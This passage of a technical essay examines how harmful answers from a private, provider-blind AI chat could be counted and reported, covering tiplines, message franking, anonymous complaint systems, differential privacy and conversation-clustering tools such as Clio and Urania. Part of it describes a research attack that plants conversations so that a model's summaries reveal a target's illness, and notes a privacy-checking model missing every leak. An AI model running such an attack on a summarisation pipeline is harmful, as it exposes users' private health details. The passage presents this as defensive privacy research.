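The totals are the same as before, so the formula still gives 5,000, half the true number. Within each row the lists are independent, so an assessor who could sort failures into conspicuous and subtle ones would calculate 240 × 150 / 18 = 2,000 and 160 × 100 / 2 = 8,000, and get the right total. But the second figure depends on just two shared failures. With one more it would fall to about 5,300, and with one fewer it would double to 16,000.

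Bias can also make the estimate too high. If the tips come mainly from young people in São Paulo and the panel consists mainly of pensioners in rural Bahia, the lists will overlap less than they should. Poor matching has the same effect. If the software misses five of the 20 shared failures because users described them differently, the estimate rises from 5,000 to about 6,700.

A mistake that affects 10,000 users is more likely to appear in the panel's donated conversations than one that affects ten. If the panel were equally likely to find every failure, the formula would work even with a selective tipline. Both lists should at least cover the same weeks and the same version of the assistant, since an update between the two counts can remove old failures and introduce new ones.

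Even a perfect estimate would give the number of distinct failures, not a harm rate. The 5,000 failures might affect 5,000 people or five million. The number also depends on how finely the assessor divides failures. Counting wrong doses separately for each medicine produces many more failures than counting them all as one. The method is most useful for deciding whether to keep looking. When most new tips match known failures, the search for the kinds of mistake that users notice is probably nearly complete.

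### Reporting a message to the company

Users can also report a message to the company that runs the app. WhatsApp has long allowed this for messages between people, and in 2021 a report included the five most recent messages in the exchange. Newton's *Q&A with WhatsApp's Will Cathcart* is an interview with the head of WhatsApp from September 2021, a week after the news organisation ProPublica had drawn attention to the human reviewers who read reported messages. Cathcart argued that people in a private conversation are still entitled to ask for help and repeat what the other person said. ProPublica later clarified that reporting doesn't break encryption. The recipient already has the text and chooses to disclose it.

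People use WhatsApp's report button heavily. Cathcart said reports helped WhatsApp ban millions of accounts a month and make about 400,000 referrals in a year to the American centre that handles child exploitation cases. Outsiders learned much less from these reports. ProPublica's *How Facebook Undermines Privacy Protections for Its 2 Billion WhatsApp Users* pointed out that WhatsApp's parent company published quarterly figures on the accounts it had acted against on Facebook and Instagram, but none for WhatsApp.

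Reporting an assistant raises fewer privacy objections than reporting a person, because the assistant has no privacy to lose. The user's questions are the sensitive part. Five messages may also be too few to judge an answer in a long conversation about suicide, so the user should be able to choose how much of the conversation to include and review it before sending.

The company's incentives also differ between reports of spam and reports about its AI. WhatsApp wants to remove spammers, but a report of a dangerous answer from Meta AI is evidence against Meta's own product. Meta has good reasons to fix such a fault but fewer to publish how many people reported it. A second button that sends the same report to an independent tipline would let outsiders check Meta's count.

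### Proving that a reported message is genuine

Anyone can invent a harmful message and report it. Message franking lets a platform check that a reported message passed through its service, even though the platform couldn't read the message when it was sent.

The sender's phone picks a random key and combines it with the message to compute a short tag. It puts the key inside the encrypted message and attaches the tag outside, where the platform can see it. The tag reveals nothing about the text to anyone without the key. The platform uses a secret of its own to stamp the tag, then delivers the message, tag and stamp. The recipient's phone decrypts the message, recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two tags don't match. To report the message, the recipient sends the platform the text, the key, the tag and the stamp. The platform recomputes the tag and checks its stamp, and this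 check fails if anyone has changed even one word of the text.

In a provider-blind chat, the enclave would take the sender's place and could compute one tag over the question and answer together, so that nobody could report a real answer with a different question. Meta's servers would add the time to the tag but would have to leave out anything that identified the user.

Franking avoids the danger that signed answers would pose to a user whose violent partner found them, because only the holder of the platform's secret can check a stamp. But this also means an independent tipline would depend on Meta to confirm that each report was genuine, and a company could be slow to confirm embarrassing ones. A regulator could avoid this by requiring an outside body to apply the stamps and keep the secret.

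### Counting complaints anonymously

If a platform can trace a reported message to its first sender, one hostile recipient can expose a whistle-blower by reporting their message. Liu, Roche and colleagues designed a system called FACTS to prevent this, described in *Fighting Fake News in Encrypted Messaging* (2021). It hides a message and its originator from the platform until roughly a set number of users have complained.

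The platform stores one long row of bits that all start at 0. Each new message gets a random set of positions in that row. People who have received the message can work out its positions, but the platform can't. A user's phone may change bits only within a small set of positions assigned to that user, which limits how much one person can inflate a count. When a user complains about a message, their phone looks for a 0 in a position that belongs to both the message and the user, and changes it to 1. If it finds none, it changes another of the user's bits instead. The platform can see who complained, but not which message they complained about.

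Complaints about different messages share the same row, so the count is approximate. Suppose the row has a million bits, a message has 1,000 positions, and complaints about other messages have set 50,000 bits. About 50 of the message's positions will then be 1 by chance. If a phone finds 300, the extra 250 or so suggest that people have complained about this message. Once the count passes a fixed limit, the phone alerts the platform and reveals the message for review.

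The row takes up about 12 megabytes, and Liu, Roche and colleagues report that the threshold was accurate to within 3% in most realistic settings. They also list several weaknesses. The system works best with thresholds in the hundreds or more. The row fills up, so the platform has to reset it periodically. A large enough group of dishonest users can expose a harmless message. The platform can also use timing to guess which message a complaint is about, for example if Bruno complains a minute after Ana sends him a message.

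Bell and Eskandarian (2024), in *Anonymous Complaint Aggregation for Secure Messaging*, replaced the approximate count with an exact one and criticised FACTS for letting a user complain repeatedly about the same message. Their system divides the work between the platform and an outside moderator. The platform knows who is reporting but can't read the reports, which it shuffles and passes on in batches. The moderator sees a fingerprint of each reported message but not who reported it. If one person reports the same message twice, both reports produce the same tag, and the moderator discards one. Handling a report takes each side less than a millisecond of computing time.

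The exact count requires that the platform and the moderator not pool their data. If they did, they could identify a message's author after one report. Someone with enough fake accounts could also reach any threshold alone. In both systems, a malicious recipient can still give a message directly to the platform.

Neither system would work on an assistant's answers without changes, because both count complaints about the same message, and an answer with one reader can get only one complaint. Even a threshold of two complaints would keep nearly every harmful answer hidden permanently.

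Bell and Eskandarian's design could probably count complaints about a type of failure instead, because the item it counts doesn't have to match the text in the report. A user's phone could file a complaint under "children's medicine, dose too high" and attach the encrypted answer. Once 50 different people had complained under that heading, the moderator and the platform could together decrypt the 50 answers. Before then, the moderator could see the running count for each heading, which seems harmless for broad headings but less so for rare ones. Users, or a small model on their phones, would also have to choose the right heading.

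A rule that nobody may look at a message until 50 people have complained about it matters less for AI assistants than for rumours. The threshold exists to protect the message's author, but the author of an assistant's answers is a company's product. Here the user who asked the question needs protection, and anonymous reporting and the removal of names would do more for that user than a threshold.

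### What Incognito Chat offers now

Neither Meta's launch announcement for Incognito Chat nor its October 2026 white paper on the system behind it mentions a way to report a bad answer. The white paper invites researchers to report security flaws through Meta's bug bounty programme, but a wrong dose recommendation is not a security flaw. The app may have a report option that neither document mentions. If it does, the text of a reported answer has to come from the user's phone, because Meta has no copy.

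Users who spot a mistake right away can copy the answer and send it to a tipline, a newspaper or a regulator, but none of them can confirm that the copy is genuine.

Most people won't notice an error before the session ends and the text disappears. A parent who learns from a doctor the next morning that a dose was too high can only describe the answer from memory, and may not remember whether the assistant wrote 5 ml or 15 ml.

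Meta could fix this without reading anyone's chats. When a user closes a session, the app could offer to keep an encrypted copy on the phone for three days, solely so the user can report it. The offer should be off by default, because some people choose Incognito Chat to hide their questions from someone who has access to their phone, and even a three-day copy might put them in danger.

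## Counting harmful answers without reading them

Tiplines and report buttons catch only the mistakes that users notice. A safety classifier inside the enclave could label every answer while the text still exists. The system could then publish only a weekly count, such as "1,500 flagged answers", so no question, answer or name would leave the enclave.

A single exact total can expose someone. Suppose a company publishes the exact number of flagged answers in each town, and only one person in a small town used the assistant that week. A total of 1 reveals that this person received a flagged answer. Even in a group of 1,000, someone who runs 999 fake accounts can subtract what those accounts reported from the total to learn about the one real user. Differential privacy makes this subtraction unreliable by adding random noise to the total before anyone sees it.

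### What differential privacy promises

Let M be the procedure that turns users' reports into a published number, and let A and B be two sets of reports that differ in one person's report. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(A) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(B) ∈ S]

Any result would have been almost as likely if any one person had reported something else. The privacy budget, epsilon (ε), limits how much the two probabilities can differ. At ε = 1 they differ by a factor of at most about 2.7, and at ε = 0.1 by at most about 1.1. If an employer thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain employee received a flagged answer, the published total at ε = 1 can raise that estimate to at most about 2.7%, even if the employer knows what everyone else reported.

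The noise usually comes from the Laplace distribution, in which each step of one away from zero makes a value e^ε times less likely. One person can change a count by at most one, which changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. The standard deviation of the noise is √2/ε, or about 1.4 at ε = 1, however many people take part.

The differential privacy guarantee covers only the published number. In *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST, Near and Darais (2023) warn that a breach of the raw data nullifies the guarantee. The designers therefore have to decide who holds the raw reports and who adds the noise.

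### Three places to add the noise

In this illustration, each of one million phones picks one of its user's answers at random each week and reports 1 if the classifier flagged it and 0 if not. Of the million answers picked in a week, 1,500 are harmful. Epsilon is 1, and for now the classifier makes no mistakes.

The most cautious design adds noise to each report on the phone before sending it. In randomised response, the phone sends its true report with probability e/(1 + e), about 73%, and the opposite with probability 27%. Anyone who intercepts a 1 can't tell whether it is real. If there were no harmful answers, the million phones would send about 268,941 ones by chance. With 1,500 harmful answers they send about 269,634, only 693 more. To recover the 1,500, an analyst subtracts 268,941 and divides by 0.46, the difference between the two probabilities. The division also magnifies the random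 variation, giving the estimate a standard deviation of about 960. Its 95% interval runs from roughly −380 to 3,380, so the data are compatible with no harmful answers.

NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy* notes that Apple's version of this method gave useful results only for the most popular emojis. A larger service would get more useful results because the noise grows only with the square root of the number of phones. With 100 million phones and the same harm rate, there would be 150,000 cases, and the noise would have a standard deviation of 9,600.

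Secure aggregation splits each report between two servers run by different organisations. To report a 1, a phone might send 738 to one server and 263 to the other. These shares add up to 1,001, which counts as 1 because the servers' arithmetic wraps round to zero at 1,000. (A real system would use a far larger number than 1,000.) Each share alone is a random number. Each server adds up the shares it receives, and only adding the two sums together gives the total of all the reports.

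Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh proposed a system of this kind, called Prio, in 2017. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, is turning the approach into a common protocol. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) is the twentieth draft, dated 21 October 2026. The servers can check that a report is valid, for example that it is a 0 or a 1 and not 5,000, but they can't check that it is true. Reports stay private as long as one of the two servers follows the protocol, but a correct total requires both to follow it, since either can change the result.

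Noise is optional in the protocol. Without it, the attack with 999 fake accounts still works, because the servers publish an exact total. If each server adds its own noise at ε = 1, one honest server is enough to protect everyone, and the combined noise has a standard deviation of about 2. Geoghegan and colleagues also recommend that phones report at regular intervals whether or not they have a flagged answer, because otherwise the arrival of a report would reveal the harm.

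An enclave can add the noise instead. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a system of this kind that Google already runs. A phone encrypts its data and attaches a policy that sets the value of epsilon and lists the programs allowed to process the data. A key service, which also runs in an enclave, gives the decryption key only to those programs. A language model labels each upload separately, another program totals the labels and adds noise, and only the noisy totals come out. Google has used the system to find out which topics people record in its Recorder app.

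The key service also tracks how often the system has used each upload. It keeps this record in the same database as the keys, so an operator who wiped the record to get a fresh privacy budget would destroy the keys too. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as how long a program takes to run.

| Where the noise is added | Standard deviation at ε = 1 | Whom users have to trust |
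|---|---|---|
| On each phone | 960 | Only their own phone and app |
| At two servers that each hold half of every report | About 2 | At least one of the two servers |
| In an attested enclave | 1.4 | The chip maker and whoever checks the code |

For Incognito Chat, the enclave is the natural choice because the answers are already there. Secure aggregation could also work. The enclave would send the label to the phone along with the encrypted answer, and the phone would split the label between two outside servers. No enclave would store the count, so a later break-in wouldn't expose it, but this method requires two organisations that users believe won't cooperate.

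### How the budget runs out

Epsilon adds up. If one person's data go into two releases at ε = 1 each, the combined guarantee is only ε = 2.

Each report a user makes weakens that user's privacy. Google's system currently protects each upload separately, so a person who makes 20 uploads has a combined epsilon of up to 20. The permitted factor is then e²⁰, about 485 million, which is too large to give meaningful protection. The usual solution is to cap how many flagged answers each user can add to the total. With a cap of ten, the noise needed to hide any one user is ten times as large as with a cap of one, and has a standard deviation of 14.

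Incognito Chat's enclave can't cap each user's reports by itself, because it can't link one user's requests to each other. Meta could issue each account one reporting token a week, using the same kind of anonymous tokens that already limit how often people use the service. The tokens would also make it harder to flood the count with false reports.

Categories and repeated releases also use up the privacy budget. The table shows the noise when a single budget of ε = 1 is split equally across all of them.

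| What the company publishes | Noise added in the enclave | Noise added on each phone |
|---|---|---|
| One total | 1.4 | 960 |
| 20 categories of harm, once | 28 per category | 20,000 per category |
| One total a week for a year | 74 per week | 52,000 per week |
| 20 categories a week for a year | 1,470 per figure | 1,040,000 per figure |

In the last row, the noise from the phones exceeds the number of users. The enclave could still publish a useful weekly total, but if it published weekly counts for 20 categories, the noise would hide any harm with fewer than a few thousand cases. These figures assume that one user's report could change the count in every category. Methods that accept a tiny probability that the privacy guarantee fails need less noise.

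A company can avoid most of this by promising ε = 1 for each week separately. It should say that the promise covers only what someone did in a single week, and that ε can reach 52 over a year.

### When the classifier is the larger problem

A safety classifier raises false alarms, just as a model grader does. Suppose this one has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of harmful answers, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it passes 99% of harmless ones. It flags 1,350 of the 1,500 harmful answers and 9,985 of the 998,500 harmless ones, so only 12% of its 11,335 flags are correct. Laplace noise of 1.4 is trivial compared with nearly 10,000 false alarms.

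It is possible to correct for this. The flagged rate consists of the harmful answers that the classifier catches and the harmless ones it flags by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. In the example, the formula gives (0.011335 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0015, which is the correct rate.

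It is right only because the assessor knew the error rates exactly. The next table shows what happens if the assessor assumes a specificity of 99% and the true value is slightly different.

| True specificity | Flagged answers | Corrected estimate (truth: 1,500) |
|---|---|---|
| 98.9% | 12,334 | 2,622 |
| 99.0% | 11,335 | 1,500 |
| 99.1% | 10,337 | 378 |
| 99.2% | 9,338 | −744 |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the assumed specificity moves the estimate by about 1,100 cases. To measure a specificity of 99% to within a tenth of a point, people would have to grade about 38,000 harmless answers. Getting the estimate to within about 110 cases would take 3.8 million. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the estimate turns negative when the flagged rate is lower than the assumed rate of false alarms. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used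 a model to search police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, likewise concluded that for events near one in a thousand, the corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is almost perfect.

Sensitivity matters much less here. If the classifier really caught only 80% of harmful answers, the corrected estimate would be 1,331 instead of 1,500. But a classifier that misses nearly everything is useless. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a model that checked the conversations of automated transaction agents and found cases where it had flagged nothing. No formula can turn a flagged rate of zero into an estimate if the classifier may be unable to detect the problem.

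If a phone reported whether any of the week's 20 answers was flagged, and the classifier's mistakes were independent, 18% of users with only harmless answers would send a 1. Reporting on a single answer chosen at random keeps false positives from adding up across the week's answers.

Comparisons over time are safer only if the error stays constant, so that it cancels out. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models grade two other models' answers to biology questions. The graders were much better at judging one model's answers than the other's. When Fiedler corrected both scores using the graders' error rates on one model's answers, the corrected scores ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence.

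The same could happen when Meta updates its assistant. Suppose a new version gives 2,000 harmful answers instead of 1,500, but its more careful tone causes fewer false alarms, raising the classifier's specificity from 99.0% to 99.1%. The classifier flags 10,782 answers, fewer than before, and correcting that count with the old error rates gives an estimate of about 880 harmful answers. The published figure would then show a 40% fall, although the number of harmful answers had risen by a third.

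A stricter classifier helps more than a better formula. A classifier with a specificity of 99.99% would raise only about 100 false alarms per million harmless answers. One way to reach that specificity is to flag an answer only if two different models agree that it is harmful, though this usually means missing more of the harmful ones.

### Where the labels would come from

To measure the classifier's errors, people have to grade answers like the ones it will classify, but nobody has those answers in a provider-blind chat.

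*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Microsoft to detect eight risky behaviours in chatbots, such as claiming to have feelings or presenting themselves as better than human friends. The researchers generated 47,062 artificial responses, had language models label them, and compared a selection of the labels with one person's judgements. They then ran four versions of their detector on 10,066 real responses from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The versions flagged between 0.4% and 3.8% of these responses. Nobody had labelled the WildChat responses for these behaviours, so it is unclear which version came closest to the true share.

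Unfamiliar text caused some of the errors. In conversations from the companion app Replika, a language model flagged 27% of responses as claims to have a physical body. Most of the flagged responses contained role-play stage directions, which the researchers had excluded from their artificial data. Akpinar and colleagues suggest testing on artificial and public data so that staff don't have to read private chats, but warn that the calibration may not hold in real use.

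Meta has a better source of test data in its ordinary assistant's conversations. But a classifier that wrongly flags few answers to homework questions may wrongly flag many in long conversations about grief, which are probably more common in Incognito Chat. Scripted tests can supply harmful answers for measuring sensitivity. A donor panel would come closest to real use, and 3,000 donors with 13 graded answers each would provide about the 38,000 needed, though several answers from one person are somewhat less informative than the same number from different people.

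Grading the flagged answers takes far fewer labels. Suppose the app asks users at random to donate an answer together with its label, and 1,000 of the donated answers are flagged. If doctors find that 119 of these are harmful, the assessor can multiply 11.9% by the 11,335 flags to get about 1,350 true cases, with a margin of roughly 230, much smaller than 38,000 harmless answers would give. The assessor still needs an outside estimate of how many cases the classifier missed, and reluctance to donate can bias the result, as it can in a donor panel. The app should invite users with and without flagged answers in the same words, because otherwise anyone looking at the screen could tell from the invitation that something was wrong.

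### What may leave Meta's enclave

Meta's system already has channels that could carry a count. According to Meta's white paper, text logs can leave the enclave only if they match a pattern on an approved list. Meta builds the list into the enclave's software, so the public fingerprint covers it, and any change requires new code and a review. Meta exports numeric counters without filtering them inside the enclave, reasoning that such numbers contain no user data, but staff review each counter beforehand. A program outside the enclave reads the counters periodically.

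An ordinary counter of flagged answers would be a mistake because it could reveal which conversation was flagged. If the outside program reads an enclave's counter every minute, and the count rises from 41 to 42 while only one conversation is active, Meta knows that the classifier flagged that conversation. For features where the phone connects directly to the enclave, Meta may also see the user's internet address. The white paper describes limits on how finely Meta can track processor load over time, but it mentions no such limit for service counters.

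Meta has a rule that seems to forbid this. The white paper states, under "non-observability", that Meta and WhatsApp must not be able to observe anything that would let them infer a classifier's output. Even the amount of data passing between the orchestrator and a classifier must stay hidden.

Taken literally, the rule also forbids a noisy weekly total, because the total reveals how often the classifier flags something, which is information about its output. But according to the white paper, the rule is meant to keep users' data confidential while the system processes it. A total drawn from a million users, with noise at ε = 1, reveals almost nothing to Meta about any one of them, so it is consistent with that purpose and with Meta's central promise that nobody else can see the messages. Meta should still change the wording and tell users before it starts counting, because people who chose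 the mode for its strict promise should learn about an exception from Meta rather than from a researcher who finds it in the code.

Meta would also need new software. The enclaves that handle chats store nothing and restart regularly, so a separate enclave would have to collect the labels for a week, add the noise once and release one number. Each chat enclave would have to send it a message of the same size for every answer, flagged or not, so that the traffic wouldn't reveal how many answers were flagged. Meta has relevant experience because its engineers built Papaya, an analytics system that Cheu and colleagues compare with Google's.

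### Who should receive the count, and how it could be misused

The total should be public. Once the enclave has added the noise, showing the total to more people doesn't weaken privacy any further, because nothing anyone does with a differentially private result can weaken its guarantee. If only Meta received the total, it could hide a month with many harmful answers. Giving Meta and a regulator separate noisy totals would be worse than publishing a single one, because each would use up some of the privacy budget and anyone with both could average them to remove some of the noise.

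Publishing the count also gives the company a reason to make it look low. Raising the threshold at which the classifier flags an answer would cut the count without making any answer safer. Outsiders could see from the public log that the threshold had changed, but not whether it had gone up or down. An outside body should therefore set the threshold, or run a fixed set of test answers through every new version of the classifier.

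Even a poor classifier can serve as an alarm if it stays the same from week to week. If the number of harmful answers in the example doubled to 3,000, the number of flags would rise by about 1,335, several times the normal weekly variation. But with noise added on a million phones, a rise of that size would be easy to miss. An alarm would not prove that harm had increased, but testers would know which week and category to investigate. This seems to be the best use of such a count, and it doesn't require trusting the corrected total.

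The most serious objection is that the list of things to count can grow. With a small change to the code, a system that counts wrong doses this year could count questions about abortion or protests next year. Adding noise to the counts doesn't prevent this, because noise protects individuals and not groups. A government can learn which city asks the most questions about protests without knowing anyone's name. It could also order the company to add such a category, to publish figures for smaller areas, or to make the flags used for counting identify the user.

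Outsiders could see from the public log that the software had changed, but they would discover a new counter only if somebody read the program files. Models and system prompts stay private, so a company could redefine "harmful" inside the classifier without any visible change in the program. Google's design has a similar gap, because its public policy fixes epsilon and the program that adds the noise, but not the exact instructions for labelling each upload. The operator could replace a question about failures with one about politics without breaking any privacy guarantee.

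A harm counter should therefore have a short public list of categories, and the log should include the full text of each definition, not just its fingerprint. The phone should not connect if the list has changed since the user last agreed to it. The same software should fix the minimum amount of noise and the minimum group size for publishing a total. *CanaryBench* (2026), a study of privacy leaks in summaries of chatbot conversations, also recommends that companies let people opt out of such analytics and set rules on access and retention. Opting out would bias the count in the same way as refusing to donate, but less so if few people did it.

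These safeguards would make it difficult to expand the counter secretly, but they can't stop a government that openly orders an expansion. That risk exists without a counter too, since a classifier that blocks dangerous answers already produces the same labels inside the enclave, but a counter adds a way for those labels to get out. A weekly total for four or five medical and crisis-related harms seems worth the risk where courts and the press can challenge such an order. Elsewhere, scripted tests and volunteers are safer because neither requires a new channel out of the enclave.

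## Summarising private conversations to find unexpected harms

A count of harms includes only the kinds listed in advance. If an assistant starts telling people with epilepsy to stop taking their tablets before a blood test, and nobody thought to list that mistake, the weekly total may not change. Finding the mistake requires some description of what the conversations contain. Several systems now sort conversations into groups and publish a short description of each group. These descriptions have to be specific enough to reveal a new harm without identifying anyone.

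### Clio

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the first well-documented system of this kind, which Anthropic built for its assistant Claude. A language model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Clio turns each answer into an embedding and uses k-means, a standard algorithm, to group conversations whose embeddings are close together. A second model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a short summary. Analysts see the summaries and the group sizes but not the conversations.

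Clio has four privacy safeguards. The first model and the model that writes the summaries both have instructions to leave out private details. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. Another model then reads the finished summaries and removes any that still contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues considered differential privacy hard to apply to such rich text, so they relied on tests instead. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in the final summaries. Clio also put 94% of 19,476 invented conversations in the right categories, compared with 5% for random guessing.

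Anthropic has used Clio to find abuse that isn't visible in any single conversation, including a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to write search engine spam. In 2026 Anthropic let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR design their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that the results depended heavily on how the researchers worded their questions, and that errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's conversations. Anthropic withheld the results of one Oxford question because it suspected a problem with the wording.

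Group sizes are also a poor measure of how common a harm is. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, and each conversation goes into only one group, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. The labels can also be exaggerated, such as "overconfidence" for a correct answer without caveats.

### What leaked in tests

*CanaryBench* planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings in 3,000 artificial conversations. When the published summaries quoted examples, 50 of the 52 groups that contained a planted string leaked at least one. The leaks stopped when the system withheld groups of fewer than 25 conversations and deleted anything that looked like contact details, but this also reduced the number of published groups from 54 to 32. The result is weaker than it appears because the deletion rules included the patterns of the planted strings,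 and they would not have caught an identifying description such as "the only dentist in a small Welsh town".

Clio's summaries describe conversations rather than quote them, so it needs a harder privacy test. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio, run on public conversations mixed with invented medical ones. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and planted conversations designed to make the published summary reveal the target's illness.

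With the most vulnerable family of models, the attack named an illness for 65% of targets and was almost always right. With Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions, it named one for 17% of targets and was always right. An informed guess from the same facts would have been right for about a quarter of those targets. These runs covered about 1,000 conversations. With 100,000, an attacker who knew five symptoms could learn the illness of only 2% of targets, so the risk to an ordinary user in a large study is probably small.

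The model that checks summaries for private information flagged none of the 163 summaries from which the attack extracted an illness. It gave more than half of them the top score for privacy, because they contained no names or places and it treated age, gender and symptoms as too general to matter.

Anthropic thinks an attacker could plant conversations, but that it would be too difficult to be worth the effort, because the attacker wouldn't know a study's dates or question in advance and the planted conversations would have to be selected in random sampling. Anthropic also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the published summaries, and the team identified nobody. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design, and that the Imperial audit did not cover such an attacker.

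The disagreement matters more for provider-blind chat. Anthropic already holds the conversations that Clio summarises, even if a summary reveals too much to one of its analysts. If Meta ran the same system on Incognito Chat, a summary that revealed too much would give Meta information it promised it could not see. Safeguards that depend on a model following instructions are too weak to keep that promise.

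### How Urania adds noise

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, built a system at Google that adds differential privacy to this process. It works in five steps:

1. A language model condenses each conversation into at most 20 words, and Urania turns this summary into an embedding.
2. A differentially private version of k-means chooses the centres of the groups, with enough noise to hide the influence of any one conversation. Each conversation joins the nearest centre, but Urania never publishes which one.
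3. Urania counts the conversations in each group, adds noise to the count, and skips groups whose noisy count is too low.
4. For a sample of conversations from each remaining group, a model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the count for each keyword and keeps the most frequent ones.
5. A language model writes the group's description from those keywords alone.

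The last model never receives a conversation, so no planted instruction can make it repeat one. The keyword list could expose someone if it contained a word only one person had used, so Urania builds the list from public conversations or through another differentially private step.

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio on the same public conversations. The table shows the share of the simplified Clio's topics that Urania also found. Epsilon is the sum of the privacy budgets for all of Urania's steps.

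| Total epsilon | Topics that Urania also found |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

Even the strictest setting, ε = 5, is loose, because one conversation can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 148. At that setting, Urania lost 92% of the topics. The clustering step caused much of the loss, because the noise left fewer usable centres and put some of them where there were no conversations. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the loosest setting to 300 at the strictest. Between ε = 17 and ε = 14, the number of groups fell by only 11% while topic coverage fell by 36%, so some kinds of conversation may have disappeared altogether.

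A language model acting as judge chose Urania's descriptions over the Clio-style ones 62–70% of the time. This is weak evidence of quality, because both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when the judge scored each description separately. In one conversation, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The Clio-style system filed it under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", a label a safety team could do little with.

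The noise made Urania harder to attack. When Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on Clio, 100% of the illnesses the attack named were correct. On Urania at ε = 25, between 15% and 51% were correct, depending on the models. Urania sometimes put an unrelated illness in a description by chance, so the attacker could not tell which ones were real. At ε = 50, the share of correct illnesses rose to between 58% and 100%. Liu and colleagues' own test was milder and found little leakage from either system. A detector used to identify whether a sensitive conversation was in the data scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the Clio-style system, where random guessing would score 0.5.

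### Two million conversations about images

Google has since used Urania on a much larger scale. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.1 million conversations from early 2026 in which people asked Google's Gemini to create or edit images. It reports about 800 groups, each with at least 50 conversations. One was "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores", a category nobody is likely to have listed in advance.

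The study reports a total epsilon of at most 0.04 for each conversation, a far stricter limit than in the earlier tests. Random sampling probably explains much of the difference, because a conversation that is unlikely to be in the sample is unlikely to affect the result. Suppose each conversation has a 1% chance of being sampled and the analysis of the sample has an epsilon of 1.6. The epsilon for the whole service is then ln(1 + 0.01 × (e^1.6 − 1)), or about 0.04.

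The study is much less useful as a model for finding harm. It analysed people's requests but not the resulting images, so it could not have found a harmful output. For social and recreational uses, the researchers kept only the groups that matched trends already known from the press and social media, which would have excluded any unexpected uses. They also could not read conversations to check the classifications, and they describe the results as directional rather than precise.

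Urania's clustering may improve. Tucker-Ray and colleagues cite two newer designs from October 2026, SHIP and CALLIOPE, the second of which does without embeddings.

### Moving the analysis into enclaves

Urania still needs conversations that the company running it can read. In October 2025, Cheu and colleagues presented Google's enclave analytics as a step toward "provably private" insights. This system can analyse conversations without letting Google read them, provided that the chip maker doesn't cooperate with Google and somebody inspects the code. Inspection is easier than with Meta's system because outsiders can rebuild Google's programs from public source code.

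The system can also find categories nobody listed, because it can publish any label that enough uploads share. Slides published by USENIX (2026) appear to use "alien encounter" as an example of a label too rare to release. The slides give an epsilon of 1 per user for discovering labels, which is stronger than the per-upload protection in the 2025 paper.

According to the slides, Google analyses Recorder transcripts with Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, on ordinary processors in batches of up to roughly 100,000 inputs. The system doesn't yet group labels by meaning, so "wrong dose" and "dosage error" would count as two categories, and each might be too rare to publish. Cheu and colleagues list differentially private clustering as future work that requires enclaves with graphics processors.

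### Users with many conversations

Urania's privacy guarantee covers one conversation, but a person in distress may have dozens. At ε = 0.04 per conversation, someone with 100 conversations in the data has a combined ε of up to 4, which allows their conversations to change the probability of a given output by a factor of about 55.

*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) proposes DP-SPIN, a system that limits each person's total influence. It starts from a fixed list of concepts, such as "medicine doses" or "trouble at work". For each conversation, it divides one point among the concepts mentioned. It then adds up each user's points and, if the total exceeds a cap, scales them down in proportion to meet it. With a cap of 4, a user with 30 points for medicine doses and 10 for trouble at work would contribute 3 and 1. Finally, the system adds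 enough noise to hide any user's contribution up to the cap, however many conversations they had.

A language model writes a report from the noisy totals, and a separate program rejects any sentence the totals don't support. This check can catch a ranking that the model invented, but it can't detect errors in the totals.

DP-SPIN uses the same concepts in every run, which makes it easier to compare one month with the next than when each run produces new groups. But it only counts what is on its list, so unlike Clio, it can't find unexpected harms. Razeghi tested it on consumer complaints and on Amazon and Yelp reviews, not on conversations with an assistant.

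| System | Who can read the conversations | What protects an individual | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio | The company that runs it | Instructions to models, minimum group sizes and staff review | About 250,000 conversations in each outside study |
| Urania | The company that runs it | Noise in the clustering, counts and keywords | 2.1 million Gemini conversations |
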